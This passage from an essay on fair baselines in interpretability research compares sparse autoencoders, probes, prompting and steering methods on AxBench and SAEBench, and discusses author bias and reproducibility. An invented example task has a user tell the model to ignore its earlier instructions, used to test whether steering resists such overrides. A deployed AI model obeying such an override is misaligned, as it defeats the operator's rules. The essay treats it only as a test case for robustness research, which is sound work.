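*Sam Marks's Shortform*, a series of short posts, describes the baselines. The company had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers, and had given up on both. The researchers also trained probes on examples they had collected, and used the probes' directions to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. SAE latents did better than the probes at both detection and steering.

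Marks suggests two reasons. First, it was hard to collect examples that differed only in whether they used regular expressions. Second, steering with latents caused fewer side effects than changing the prompt, where the instructions were so long that fixing one problem caused another. The second reason surprised him because steering often has side effects of its own.

He also had doubts about the baselines. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their probe data, and guessed that an expert in making synthetic data could train better probes. He also expected larger models to follow the long instructions without help. In the discussion, someone proposed a simpler baseline. A program can easily recognise regular expressions, so it could reject that part of the output and have the model rewrite it. Marks thought the team should test this. The researchers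 objected that repeated attempts are expensive, but a test could have settled that.

Karvonen, Pai and colleagues trained their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, an advantage that AxBench's SAEs did not have. Training took only about nine hours on an A100 graphics processor, so the cost wouldn't deter many companies. But the result doesn't show that a general-purpose SAE would have won. Smith and colleagues regard such successes as niche, because a simple concept like "is a regular expression" is probably easy for an SAE to find. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The result is a single case from 2024, on a small model that followed long instructions less reliably than current models do.

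### The claim fixes the baseline

The right baseline is the best simple method that could support the same claim, with the same information and a similar budget.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The SAE detects a named concept better | The best probe and a prompted model, with the same labels |
| The SAE finds concepts nobody named | A language model that proposes concepts from the same texts, and a topic model |
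| The SAE removes a concept that nobody can label | Other methods that need no labels, such as deleting words |
| The probe is nearly as accurate for much less compute | The cheapest rival that reaches the same accuracy, and a combination of the two |
| The latent represents a concept in the model | Random controls, but no rival method |

A paper that makes several of these claims needs several comparisons. If its abstract claims better detection, it needs to compare the method with a probe, even if the method succeeds at discovery. But a probe's higher AUROC doesn't refute a claim that was only about discovery.

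## Does it matter when benchmark authors also propose methods?

It matters most for results about the authors' own method. In one area of bioinformatics, new methods beat older ones in 95% of comparisons by their own authors, but in only 64% of later comparisons by other people. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, so ReFT-r1's lead over other ways of editing activations deserves the most doubt. AxBench's main findings, that prompting steers best and that SAEs do badly, depend much less on who wrote the benchmark.

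### How an interest can shape a benchmark

People who propose a method usually have to test it themselves. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) points out that referees and several bioinformatics journals require authors to compare their algorithm with others, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner". As a result, according to the paper, the proposed method comes out best in "an unreasonable majority of cases".

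When a team builds a benchmark and also proposes a method, it can make design choices that are each defensible but all help its method. Suppose a team has noticed that older detectors miss a topic such as baseball when a long post mentions it only once, and has designed a detector to fix this. Its benchmark will probably contain many long posts, because the team has been thinking about that problem. The team will also supply about as many labelled examples as its detector needs, and choose a score that rewards finding single mentions.

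The team can also change the benchmark while it is still designing the method. Suppose it tries five variants of its detector on four draft versions of the benchmark. All the variants are equally good on average, but some suit a given version better than others, which makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, an outside team that tries five variants on one fixed version can report a best score that averages 2.3 points above the mean. The benchmark's own team can report the best of 20 scores, which averages 3.7 points above the mean. A rival method that nobody adjusts gets no such gain on average. Separate validation data don't remove the advantage, because they come from the same version of the benchmark.

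Few teams would deliberately bias a benchmark toward their own method, but it can happen gradually. A team revises a metric when the results look wrong, and they tend to look wrong when a method the team believes in scores poorly.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) describes a related problem as perhaps the subtlest source of over-optimism. Researchers improve a new algorithm by trial and error, which fits it to the datasets they use during development. Some of this probably happens before publication, where readers can't see it, although many papers report several variants of the new method. Authors may also be less familiar with a rival method, and so run it with poor settings or in a version that experts know to be worse.

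### Measured effects in other fields

Boulesteix and colleagues looked through about 5,100 articles published from 2010 to 2012 in seven bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning journals. They found 55 that compared at least two classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that its method was worse than the existing ones. Some claimed it was better, some that it was about as accurate but had another advantage such as speed, and some only that it was about as good. The other 12 articles compared existing methods, and five found no clear winner.

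That survey can't separate bias from progress, since new methods may really be better, and researchers may abandon the bad ones before writing a paper. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. The team studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical changes at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They searched 27 studies for pairs of methods that had been compared twice, first by the newer method's creators and later by people who had created neither method. The later paper could still introduce a third method.

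The table shows how often the newer method won, with ties counting as half a win:

| | Paper that introduced the newer method | Later papers by other people |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| One verdict per experiment | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer methods won more than half of the later comparisons, so they were probably better on average. But they won far less often than they did in their own authors' papers. Because both columns cover the same pairs of methods, real progress can't easily explain the difference.

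Authors' own methods also came first less often in individual experiments than in the overall verdicts of their papers. Buchka and colleagues connect this with Norel and colleagues' observation that when a paper uses more than two metrics, most new methods do not come first on every metric. A paper's detailed results may therefore be more balanced than its conclusion.

Some of the difference comes from luck rather than biased tests. A method that was lucky in its first experiments is more likely to be published, and its luck won't carry over to later ones. Buchka and colleagues also meant the study as an illustration and didn't search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced which methods. They counted how often each method won but not by how much, and gave no confidence intervals because many of the comparisons depend on each other.

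Biased papers can still contain useful comparisons. The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks about programs that match short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and Bowtie second. The post's author concluded that Bowtie was the best, because its ranking was the one result on which people with competing interests agreed. Boulesteix and colleagues considered extracting comparisons between rival methods from papers that introduce new ones, but warned that authors give each rival less attention than a dedicated comparison would. A rival that needs careful tuning may look worse than it is.

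Nobody appears to have made a count like Buchka and colleagues' for interpretability. One should be possible for SAEs, since papers on new designs usually compare them with older ones, and later papers often retest the same designs. The closest thing so far is Kantamneni and colleagues' test of eight SAE designs as inputs for probes, in which the newer designs had no clear advantage. But this test did not repeat the original comparisons, since most papers introducing such designs mainly claimed better reconstruction.

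The bioinformatics percentages don't transfer directly to interpretability, but the two fields share an important condition. Buchka and colleagues note that there is often no gold standard for choosing among complex methods. Without one, authors have more freedom to decide what counts as success. Interpretability researchers have the same freedom because they have no list of the concepts a model really uses.

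### How ReFT-r1 works

Seven of AxBench's eight authors are the entire author list of the 2024 paper that introduced LoReFT. The benchmark includes two of its authors' own methods: LoReFT, which is one of the fine-tuning baselines, and ReFT-r1, which is new. In steering, LoReFT ranked second of 12 methods and ReFT-r1 fifth.

ReFT-r1 learns one direction w, of length 1, for each concept. It uses this direction to detect the concept and to steer toward it. The detection score of a token with activation hᵢ is:

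aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

During training, ReFT-r1 averages the k highest scores in the passage and uses the result, s, as the steering strength at every token:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + s · w

The model then predicts the example response with these edited activations. The loss has two terms:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ) + λ Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k)

The first term is small when the edited model assigns high probability to each token yₜ of the response. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength λ on the scores of all tokens outside the top k.

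For example, suppose a response about baseball has four tokens with detection scores of 0, 6, 4 and 1, and k is 2. The two highest scores average 5, so ReFT-r1 adds 5w to the activation at every token, and the penalty on the other two scores is λ times 1. If adding a larger multiple of w would make the baseball response more probable, training can increase the multiple by turning w toward the activations of the two high-scoring tokens, which raises their detection scores. The penalty lowers the last token's score, which keeps scores low on most of the text.

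The loss has no term for whether the method classified a passage correctly. Detection improves only because the detection scores set the steering strength and the penalty keeps most scores low.

Wu and colleagues scored methods on detection and steering, and ReFT-r1 is the only method in AxBench that trains for both. A linear probe trains only for detection. LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning train only to produce the example responses, and DiffMean optimises for neither detection nor steering. Scoring these two abilities therefore favours ReFT-r1. But the choice is also natural, because researchers had already proposed SAEs, DiffMean and similar directions for both uses.

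### Training data and tuning

In both the training and test data, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contain the concept. It also wrote the hard negatives in the test set. The ordinary examples without the concept are answers by the Gemma model that the methods are supposed to steer. A method that learns from labelled examples can therefore do well partly by telling the two models' writing apart. This shortcut would also work on the test data, except on the hard negatives.

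Every supervised detector can use the shortcut, including DiffMean, the probe and the classifier that counts words, so it gives ReFT-r1 no obvious advantage over the others. It does give all of them an advantage over the SAE latent with a ready-made label, because that method doesn't use the examples. The SAE improved when Wu and colleagues chose its latents with labelled data, and some of that improvement may come from the same shortcut.

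The tuning looks fairly even, judging by the settings that Wu and colleagues list. For the 2B model, these allow 192 combinations each for ReFT-r1 and the linear probe. They tuned the methods on ten concepts that also appear among the 500 test concepts, but these are 2% of the test. If tuning had raised the average score on those ten by 0.1, the average over all 500 would have risen by 0.002.

Equal numbers of combinations don't guarantee equally good results, though. Like ReFT-r1, AxBench's *supervised steering vector* learns a direction by making the example responses more probable, but it has no detection score or sparsity penalty during training. It averaged 0.026 in steering, the worst of all the methods. On the 9B model at layer 20, it scored 0.024, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together, as ReFT-r1 does, may be the key to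 progress.

The better-tuned vectors in the later work on RePS make that explanation much less convincing. A vector trained only to make the responses more probable scored 0.788 on the same model and layer. So the supervised steering vector, the closest rival to ReFT-r1, did badly in AxBench mainly because of how the team trained it. They tried only 48 combinations of settings for it and picked among them by detection results. ReFT-r1 might also improve with the newer training, but its large lead over the simpler vector in AxBench is little evidence of the value of learning the two tasks together.

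A team that knows its own method best might be expected to make this kind of error. To the AxBench team's credit, four of its members helped publish the result that exposed it.

### Results that went against AxBench's authors

The results suggest that the benchmark was not designed to promote ReFT-r1. Prompting beat both ReFT-r1 and LoReFT in steering, and ReFT-r1 did no better on average than DiffMean and the probe in detection.

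ReFT-r1, the paper's new method, was the best detector at three of the four sites, where its AUROC averaged 0.961, against 0.950 for DiffMean. It scored only 0.869 at layer 31 of the 9B model, so it did not have the best overall average. If the paper had left out layer 31, it could have reported that its new method detected concepts best.

Wu and colleagues also tried several ways to steer with SAEs. Adding a latent's direction to the activations scored 0.165 on average, and clamping the latent scored 0.088. They used addition, the better of the two for SAEs, in the main results. They thank Neel Nanda, who helped create the Gemma SAEs, for advice on choosing latents, and they concede that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. The code and data are public, so anyone who suspects an unfair setting can change it and rerun the test.

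The abstract makes ReFT-r1 sound better than its scores. It calls the method "competitive on both tasks" and says it has interpretability advantages that prompting lacks. In steering, however, ReFT-r1 reached 61% of prompting's average score, or 80% on the smaller model alone. Boulesteix and colleagues found many papers claiming, like this abstract, that the new method performs about as well as its rivals and has some other advantage.

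Wu and colleagues' interest could also have affected the SAE results. They trained large dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean directions and offer them as replacements for SAEs, so they had some reason to want SAEs to do badly. The evidence from other teams is mixed. Arad and colleagues got clearly higher SAE scores when they reran the steering test, even before selecting better latents, but Wang and colleagues tested 90 SAEs of their own and got averages close to AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen wanted to defend SAEs but still found that prompting steered better, which makes their result good evidence for prompting's lead.

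ReFT-r1 has had less independent testing. No outside team appears to have published a rerun of its comparison with DiffMean and prompting. The methods that later overtook it on AxBench also came from people close to the project. AxBench and RePS share some authors, and Wu and colleagues thank Jiuding Sun, the first author of *HyperSteer*, for regular feedback on their work.

### SAEBench and the Matryoshka SAE

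SAEBench has a similar overlap. Adam Karvonen, who co-led the project, and Neel Nanda, who helped supervise it, were two of the four people who designed the test suite and selected the metrics. Both also helped write the paper on the Matryoshka SAE, the design that did best on five of SAEBench's eight metrics.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix feature absorption, a fault that SAEBench measures directly. Suppose an SAE has one latent for sport and another for baseball. Because training rewards having few active latents, the baseball latent can come to represent sport as well whenever the text is about baseball. The sport latent is then active for every sport except baseball. Absorption tends to get worse as dictionaries grow.

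A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and requires the earlier ones to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones. Leaving out a small extra term, its loss is:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents, and the sum runs over several values of m. If the sport latent comes early and the baseball latent comes late, some of these reconstructions have to represent baseball text without the baseball latent, so the sport latent must stay active on baseball. The trade-off is a slightly worse reconstruction when all latents are available.

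Unsurprisingly, this design does well on a metric for absorption. That is a success if absorption is a real problem for people who use SAEs. But the choice of metrics largely determines which design scores best, and two people with a stake in this design helped choose them. Bussmann and colleagues report gains on absorption, sparse probing and the removal of targeted concepts, all of which are also among SAEBench's tests, and both papers use Gemma-2-2B. The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

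Several facts make favouritism less likely. The team had helped create at least five of the seven designs it tested, so its members had competing interests. Karvonen and two colleagues on the benchmark had worked on one of these, P-annealing, which ranked sixth of seven at reconstruction when fewer than 100 latents were active. Karvonen and colleagues cite a December 2024 post by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda for the Matryoshka design, so Karvonen may have joined the later paper because the design had done well. The team also reported where the Matryoshka SAE lost, and said that methods other than SAEs did better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

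Chanin's later work is a stronger reason than the overlap to doubt the size of the Matryoshka advantage. The Matryoshka SAE had won on both of the metrics that Chanin advises against using. Without them, it wins on three of the remaining six. Karvonen and colleagues had reported margins of 30 to 40% on some metrics, and named absorption and spurious correlation removal as the clearest cases. Spurious correlation removal is one of the two metrics Chanin advises against, but the margin on absorption still stands.

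### Publishing against one's own interest

Chanin helped write SAEBench and then published work on its flaws. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda worked on the Gemma Scope SAEs and later helped report that SAE probes did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. Results like these deserve extra weight because they count against something the researchers helped build.

Suppose half of all new methods are better than their rivals, and authors report a win for 99% of the better methods and 90% of the others. The overall rate of reported wins is then close to the 95% that Buchka and colleagues found. A reported win raises the probability that the method is better only from 50% to 52%, while a reported loss lowers it to 9%. The starting figures are invented, but the asymmetry will be large wherever authors almost always report that their own method won.

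A negative result from a method's creators still needs good baselines and enough data, because their interests can change. The DeepMind team also explained in its report why it was moving to other work, and a team that changes direction has a reason to present its old approach as disappointing. This motive is weaker than wanting one's own invention to succeed, and the team still said that SAEs would be useful in some situations.

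### Neutral comparison studies

Boulesteix and colleagues argue that people who propose a method should show only that it is promising and leave the real comparison to others. They set three conditions for a *neutral comparison study*: its main purpose is to compare methods rather than introduce a new one, its authors are reasonably neutral as a group, and they choose the methods, datasets and criteria for good reasons.

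AxBench only partly meets the first condition, because it introduces ReFT-r1, and it fails the second. It does fairly well on the third, since the concepts came from a public list of SAE labels and the comparison included prompting and fine-tuning. SAEBench meets the first condition but not the second. The study of 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues was designed mainly to compare methods, and some of its authors had built SAEs, so they had an interest in the method that lost.

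Strict neutrality may be unrealistic in a field this small. Nanda, for example, helped create four of the seven SAE designs in SAEBench, helped supervise that benchmark, advised AxBench's authors, and co-wrote papers both for and against using SAEs. People without such connections may also know too little about SAEs to run them well. Even in bioinformatics, Buchka and colleagues couldn't check whether the authors they counted as neutral had personal ties to the methods.

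Neutral studies have other limits. Boulesteix and colleagues found that those in their survey used a median of five datasets, which they think is probably too few. A method that does worse on average may still be best for a particular problem. Boulesteix and colleagues also think many journals find comparisons less exciting than new methods, which might be one reason teams that build benchmarks add a method of their own.

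Bioinformatics has another solution, which depends less on evaluators being neutral. In the DREAM challenges, which one author of the paper by Norel and colleagues helped develop, organizers fix the assessment in advance and developers submit their own methods. The developers know their methods well and want them to win, but they can't change the test. For steering, SAE researchers could choose and tune the latents while other teams prepare prompts and DiffMean vectors, all for concepts that no team had seen when designing its method.

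## How can an author or a reader check a comparison?

An author can prevent most of the faults described so far by deciding six things before looking at any test results, and a reader can look for the same six in the finished paper.

1. State the claim in one sentence that names the task and the rival the method is supposed to beat.
2. List the alternatives a user already has for that task.
3. Give every method the same labelled examples, the same choice of layers, access to the same tokens and the same tuning budget.
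4. Choose all settings on validation data and keep the test data for the final scores.
5. Report every task in the suite, with the uncertainty of each score.
6. Disclose the tasks, models and settings that the team tried and dropped, with the reasons.

### The claim and the evidence it needs

The wording of the claim determines how much evidence it needs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades the support for four kinds of claim about SAE latents:

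| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (the latent represents baseball) | A label that fits selected passages | The description predicts when the latent is active on unseen passages, with and without baseball | The description also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and separates the latent from similar ones |
| Prediction (the latent helps detect baseball) | A correlation in the training data | Good results on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests on new kinds of data, the same labels for every method, and checks for confounding and leaked test data |
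| Mechanism (the model uses the latent to write about baseball) | Latents that are active together, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controlled changes in meaning, controls for the SAE's reconstruction error, and tests of other routes to the same output |
| Control (the latent steers the model toward baseball) | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Baselines with matched selection of latents, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

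Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is weak evidence of control by these criteria because it presents selected successes and no comparison with another method.

A successful edit shows that a researcher can control a model's output, but not how the model usually computes it. The survey illustrates this with an activation of three numbers, where the model's output is the sum of the second and third. One input produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and the output 1, and another produces (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. The first number differs between the inputs, but the model ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. A researcher takes the part of the first activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies it into the second activation, which becomes (1, 1, 0). The output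 rises to 1, just as it would if the researcher had copied the third number, but the third number, which normally makes the difference, is still zero.

### Equal conditions

For detecting a known concept, the survey advises starting with a well-tuned probe that gets the same number of labels as the SAE. For steering, it advises trying directions taken directly from the activations before training an SAE. AxBench's results support including prompting as a baseline for both tasks.

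Methods can't always use identical information, so a fair comparison gives each one the information the user would have. If the user has 144 labelled examples, the prompt can include a few of them.

The wording of the prompt also needs tuning. Li and colleagues (2026), whose figures the survey reproduces, amplified a group of SAE latents linked to sentiment in Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the model then classified the sentiment of short texts. They used four prompt templates:

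| Prompt | F1 without the edit | F1 with the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| T2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
| T3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| T4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

A paper that used only the first template could report a gain of 37 points. The fourth template without the edit does better than either of the first two with it. The edit still adds 3 points to the best prompt, but the survey gives only averages of three runs without their spread, so this gain could be noise.

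Kantamneni and colleagues set a good example for tuning by trying ten settings for each method, even when a method had many more possible combinations. Their datasets each had at least 100 test examples, and the average was 1,945.

Choosing a method on validation data sometimes means keeping one that doesn't score best on the test data. McKenzie and colleagues selected their attention-based probe because it did best on development data. Another design then scored slightly higher on the test data, but they reported this and kept their choice.

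Readers can also check which sources of variation an error bar includes. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe three times, and their 95% intervals reflect the variation between those runs. They give no error bars for prompted models because these return the same answer every time. But the scores of both probes and prompted models would change with a different sample of conversations, so an interval for a claim about new conversations has to include that variation too.

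The number of tasks a team ran also affects what counts as a significant win. With eight tasks, a simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by eight, so a win on any one task counts only if its p-value is below about 0.6%. This keeps the chance of any false win at or below 5%. The divisor must include every task the team ran, even those it didn't publish, which is one reason to disclose the dropped tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how psychology adopted such corrections, and began registering study plans in advance, after many published findings failed to replicate. It proposes that interpretability papers declare their task, report their uncertainty and test against random controls.

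### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A team claims that its new steering method is far better than DiffMean. The team has a suite of eight tasks, scored from 0 to 2 as in AxBench. In seven, the model must show something, such as a topic or a tone. In the eighth, "baseball ban", the model must keep baseball out of its answers while the user tells it to ignore its earlier instructions.

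The paper reports only the three tasks marked with an asterisk. The team tried 14 strengths for its own method on each task but ran DiffMean only at strength 5. The last two columns show the results a reader gets after tuning DiffMean and writing a prompt for each task.

| Task | New method | DiffMean, strength 5 | DiffMean, tuned | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball* | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
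| Cooking* | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Baseball ban* | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| French | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Formal tone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Short answers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Irony | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mean of the three reported | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

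The published comparison is 0.90 against 0.40, so the abstract says that the method more than doubles DiffMean's score.

The reader first uses validation instructions to choose the strength for DiffMean. For baseball, DiffMean scores 0.42 at strength 5, 0.84 at 10, 0.61 at 20 and 0.05 at 40, so the reader picks 10, which scores 0.80 on the test instructions. When the reader does the same for the other tasks, the new method's lead on the three reported tasks shrinks from 0.50 to 0.20.

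Prompting then matches the new method on those three tasks, at 0.90. Over all eight, the new method ties with the tuned DiffMean vector and falls 0.40 behind prompting:

| New method's lead over | Three reported tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean at strength 5 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| DiffMean, tuned | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The tie with DiffMean is uncertain. The eight differences between the two methods have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standard error of their mean is 0.20/√8, or 0.07. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about −0.17 to +0.17, assuming the tasks are independent draws from those that users care about. The new method could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than DiffMean in general, but the data don't support the claim that it is "far better".

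### A niche or a lucky pick

On the baseball ban, the new method leads tuned DiffMean by 0.40 and prompting by 0.60. This is the most interesting result in the table, and it isn't visible in the average. The overall ranking also depends on how many such tasks the suite contains. If attacks made up half of the suite's weight instead of an eighth, the new method would come first with an average of 0.77, followed by prompting at 0.74 and tuned DiffMean at 0.60. Readers who can see the score for every task can apply the weights that fit their own use.

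But the ban stands out only because someone looked through eight results and found it. Part of its lead over DiffMean is probably luck, and the share depends on the noise. The differences between the two methods have a variance of 0.20², or 0.04, which combines real differences between tasks with noise. If the noise has variance σ², and both parts follow normal distributions around zero, the lead to expect when the team repeats the task with fresh instructions is:

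expected lead = 0.40 × (1 − σ²/0.04)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected lead is 0.30. If the standard deviation is 0.2, noise explains all the variation between tasks and the expected lead is zero. An author or reader could estimate the standard deviation by rerunning a few tasks with new instructions.

Repeating the ban on baseball shows only whether the method is good at banning baseball. To claim a niche, the team has to predict a result on tasks it hasn't tried. It could predict in writing that its method will beat both tuned DiffMean and prompting at keeping a concept out of the answers when a user attacks the instruction. It would then draw ten new concepts at random, tune every method on validation data and run the test once. If the method were only as good as the better rival, it would win at least nine of the ten about 1% of the time (11/1,024, if each concept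 is an independent coin toss). Nine wins would be good evidence of a niche, while five would suggest that baseball was a lucky pick. The prediction is plausible because the RePS experiments found that, on the larger models, users could override a prompt more easily than a steering vector.

The team must define the niche before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can report a failure on ten attacks as a success on the four that were phrased as polite requests. For the same reason, someone outside the team should be able to confirm when the team made its prediction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, requires a report to state which results could have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developers registered their interpretation in advance, either publicly or with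 a credible third party. An interpretability team can register its prediction in a dated public post. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends such registration and more detailed breakdowns of results, because deciding in advance what to report makes it harder to present only the positive findings.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting does best on AxBench, but the new steering method beats prompting on TruthfulQA, BIG5 and Emotion in all three models tested. Luck is a less likely explanation because the result holds across models, although all three were tested on the same datasets. A researcher could check whether steering works better than prompting for traits and emotions by predicting the results on new ones, then testing the method against carefully tuned prompts.

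The size of the gain in that paper also depends on the baseline. On AxBench, its method scores 75% to 151% higher than difference-in-means steering but only 48% to 70% higher than the strongest activation baseline. The paper does address a common concern about tuning. When one of the method's two main hyperparameters is fixed at the same value everywhere, it still beats every other activation method in 11 of 12 settings, and in 10 when both are fixed.

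### Costs and limits

Tuning can't prove that a baseline has reached its best performance. A team that tries n random settings has a probability of 1 − 0.95ⁿ of finding at least one in the top 5%, which is 51% for 14 settings and 95% for 60. An author can fix the tuning budget in advance and plot each method's best validation score against the number of settings tried. If the baseline's curve is still rising when the budget runs out, more tuning could change the result. Equal budgets can still be unfair, as the poorly trained steering vector in AxBench showed, so it helps to ask people who know the baseline method to check its settings.

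Tuning even a modest number of settings takes many responses. In the invented example, testing 14 steering strengths on 20 validation instructions for each of eight tasks requires 2,240 responses for DiffMean alone. An AxBench-style judge gives each response three scores, or 6,720 in total. Trying five prompts per task on the same instructions takes 800 responses, so a prompting baseline takes less compute to add.

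A small group that doesn't have the resources to run the whole suite does better to cut tasks than to cut the tuning of rival methods, provided it draws the tasks at random before seeing results. Going from eight tasks to four would raise the standard error in the example from 0.07 to 0.10, but a random sample doesn't bias the comparison towards the new method, as an untuned rival does. Copying a rival's published scores takes even fewer resources, but it is safe only if the concepts, instructions and judge are the same.

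A paper can also follow every step and still be wrong, for example if its judge rewards the wrong thing. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picked tasks among the field's common pitfalls and advise authors to test on random or full sets of data and report negative cases. But they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They want a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time. Their example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

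### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some authors now treat strong baselines as normal. In June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues called their use of prompting and fine-tuning baselines "standard practice in interpretability". They cited two papers from the same year, one of them AxBench, so the standard was very new. A month later, in *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu advised starting with a prompting baseline.

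*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) underlines every activation-steering result that beats prompting, so readers can see at once where steering does better. It also tests steering and prompting together, which users can do but which a comparison of one against the other leaves out.

Conferences and workshops have mostly encouraged checks rather than required them. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, set up a reproducibility challenge for 2026 that invites people to tune a published paper's baselines more thoroughly, strengthen its trivial baselines or add newer methods to the comparison. The challenge welcomes negative results. A special track at the same workshop accepts papers of up to six pages that replicate established results, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other models and datasets. Three of the workshop's eight organisers, Arad, Mueller and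 Belinkov, wrote *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which the challenge cites as evidence that a negative result does not always rule out a method.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP asks for "trivial baselines that work suspiciously well", among other things. It is in its seventh edition, so the idea predates the recent criticism of SAEs. In 2026 it began inviting authors with accepted papers to nominate the work that reported the original positive result, so that both sides can discuss the failure.

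NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, is trying out a reproducibility track in 2026. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track takes papers that report confirmations, partial replications or failures to reproduce, if the journal TMLR has already accepted them. It covers replications of work published at leading venues since 2025, which would include AxBench and the comparison of ReFT-r1 with competing methods, which has not yet been repeated.

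The closest thing to a rule is in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), which states that the NeurIPS workshop would not accept papers that "downplay or omit significant limitations". A missing baseline could count as such a limitation, but only if a reviewer notices that it is missing.

The choice of tasks has changed less. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that researchers still often evaluate steering on a few behaviours or small task sets, such as sentiment, safety and personas. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that each benchmark covers only some of what matters; one covers safety, for instance, and another covers control in many languages. A team can therefore report every task in one suite and still have picked the suite that favours its method.
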